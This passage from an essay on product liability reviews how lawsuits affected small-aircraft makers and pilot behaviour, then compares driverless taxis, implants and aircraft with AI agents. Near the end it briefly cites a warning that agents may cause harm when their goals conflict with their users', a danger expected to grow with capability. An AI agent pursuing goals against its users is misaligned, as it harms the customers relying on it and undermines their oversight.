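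GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, cites an industry study in which the cost of claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three main manufacturers said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each plane they built. Those amounts seem very large next to the average price of a new single-engine piston plane, which was nearly $112,000 in 1990.

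The cost per plane is misleading, though, because many of the claims concerned planes sold decades earlier. Dividing $210 million among 2,500 planes, roughly what the industry shipped each year in the mid-1980s, gives $84,000 per plane, while dividing it among the 18,000 built in 1978 gives about $12,000. Falling sales therefore raised the cost per plane, and may also have resulted from it. Closing a factory didn't get rid of claims over planes that customers were already flying.

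*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) nevertheless attributes a 90 percent drop in plane sales to liability. The experts GAO consulted agreed that liability played a large part, but they also mentioned recessions, the cost of flying, and people taking up other hobbies. Buyers could also choose from thousands of used planes built during the boom of the 1970s.

One major manufacturer had about 80 open lawsuits after the Act, down from around 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna reopened its piston production lines in 1996, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. That was still only 16 percent of the 1978 figure, and planes had become more expensive. GAO's experts rated the Act the most important reason for the manufacturers' recovery, but also credited the strong economy and a new system that let businesses share ownership of jets. Liability probably explains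 Cessna's return better than it explains the full extent of the earlier collapse.

The effect on safety is just as disputed. Liability was heaviest in the 1980s, yet aviation experts told GAO that manufacturers offered no important safety advances in those years. Nelson and Drews conclude that liability made flying more dangerous. As new planes became expensive, people kept flying old ones, which they say raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Others built their own planes from kits, which crash more often. The accident rate still fell over most of that period, from about 10 to about 7 per 100,000 flight hours, so the claim is that it would have fallen further without the effects of liability.

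The Act also changed how owners behaved. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, use the fact that the Act ends a manufacturer's liability for a plane when the plane turns 18. The plane was designed long before then, so any sudden change in accidents should come from the people flying it. They studied a sample of 20,000 planes between 1982 and 2003 and found that planes had fewer accidents once nobody could sue the manufacturer. Owners flew them less, especially at night, and more often filed flight plans and wore seat belts. In the published version of the study, the chance of an accident fell by 13.6 percent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's post on the blog Marginal Revolution.

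Pilots risk their own lives, and they still took more care when they could no longer sue. A business that risks only money might change its behavior at least as much. If developers had to pay for all the harm their agents did, some customers would probably give those agents more access and check them less. Shavell's defense of contributory negligence, which makes careless victims bear their own losses, would give customers a reason to check their agents but not to use them less.

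### How well do these cases fit AI agents?

| | Driverless taxis | Implants | Small aircraft | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone compare accidents with use? | Yes, per mile | Partly | Yes, per flight hour | Rarely |
| Do victims know whose product harmed them? | Usually | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| What kind of harm is typical? | Injury, damaged property | Injury | Death, injury | Lost money or data |
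| What is the closest substitute? | A human driver | Another material, if there is one | A used or homebuilt plane | Staff, a system that only advises, or a free model |

Swiss Re could compare Waymo with human drivers because a mile is much the same unit for both and people usually report crashes. Nobody has an equivalent unit for agents, since one task may take two steps and another 2,000. Many agent failures also go unnoticed, a problem cyber insurers face too. Even a good count of failures might not stay useful for long. Weil and colleagues expect most harm from driverless cars to come from a lack of ability, which should become rarer as the technology improves. Agents can also do harm because their goals conflict with their users', and Weil and colleagues warn that this danger may grow as agents become more capable.

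Angulo knew which company's car had caused the crash, and the jaw patients knew who had made their implants, but a business whose customer records leak may never find out that an agent was involved. Angulo and the jaw patients had also suffered physical injuries, for which courts readily award damages, while most harm from agents so far has been economic. For both reasons, AI developers are likely to pay for a smaller share of the harm than the companies in these three industries did.

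Aircraft manufacturers could also be held liable for planes they had sold half a century earlier. AI developers retire most of their models within a few years, so they will probably have fewer old products to answer for. Models published for anyone to download are an exception, because people can keep using them indefinitely.

Liability's effect on design may depend most on what can replace the product. Waymo's taxis and human drivers both get the passenger home, so a company can switch from one to the other without giving the customer less. A non-agentic system is a weaker substitute for an AI agent because it leaves the customer with work to do. For many customers, an agent they build themselves from a free model is a closer substitute. Like the kit planes of the 1980s, these homemade agents would become more attractive as the commercial product became more expensive, and they could well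 be more dangerous.
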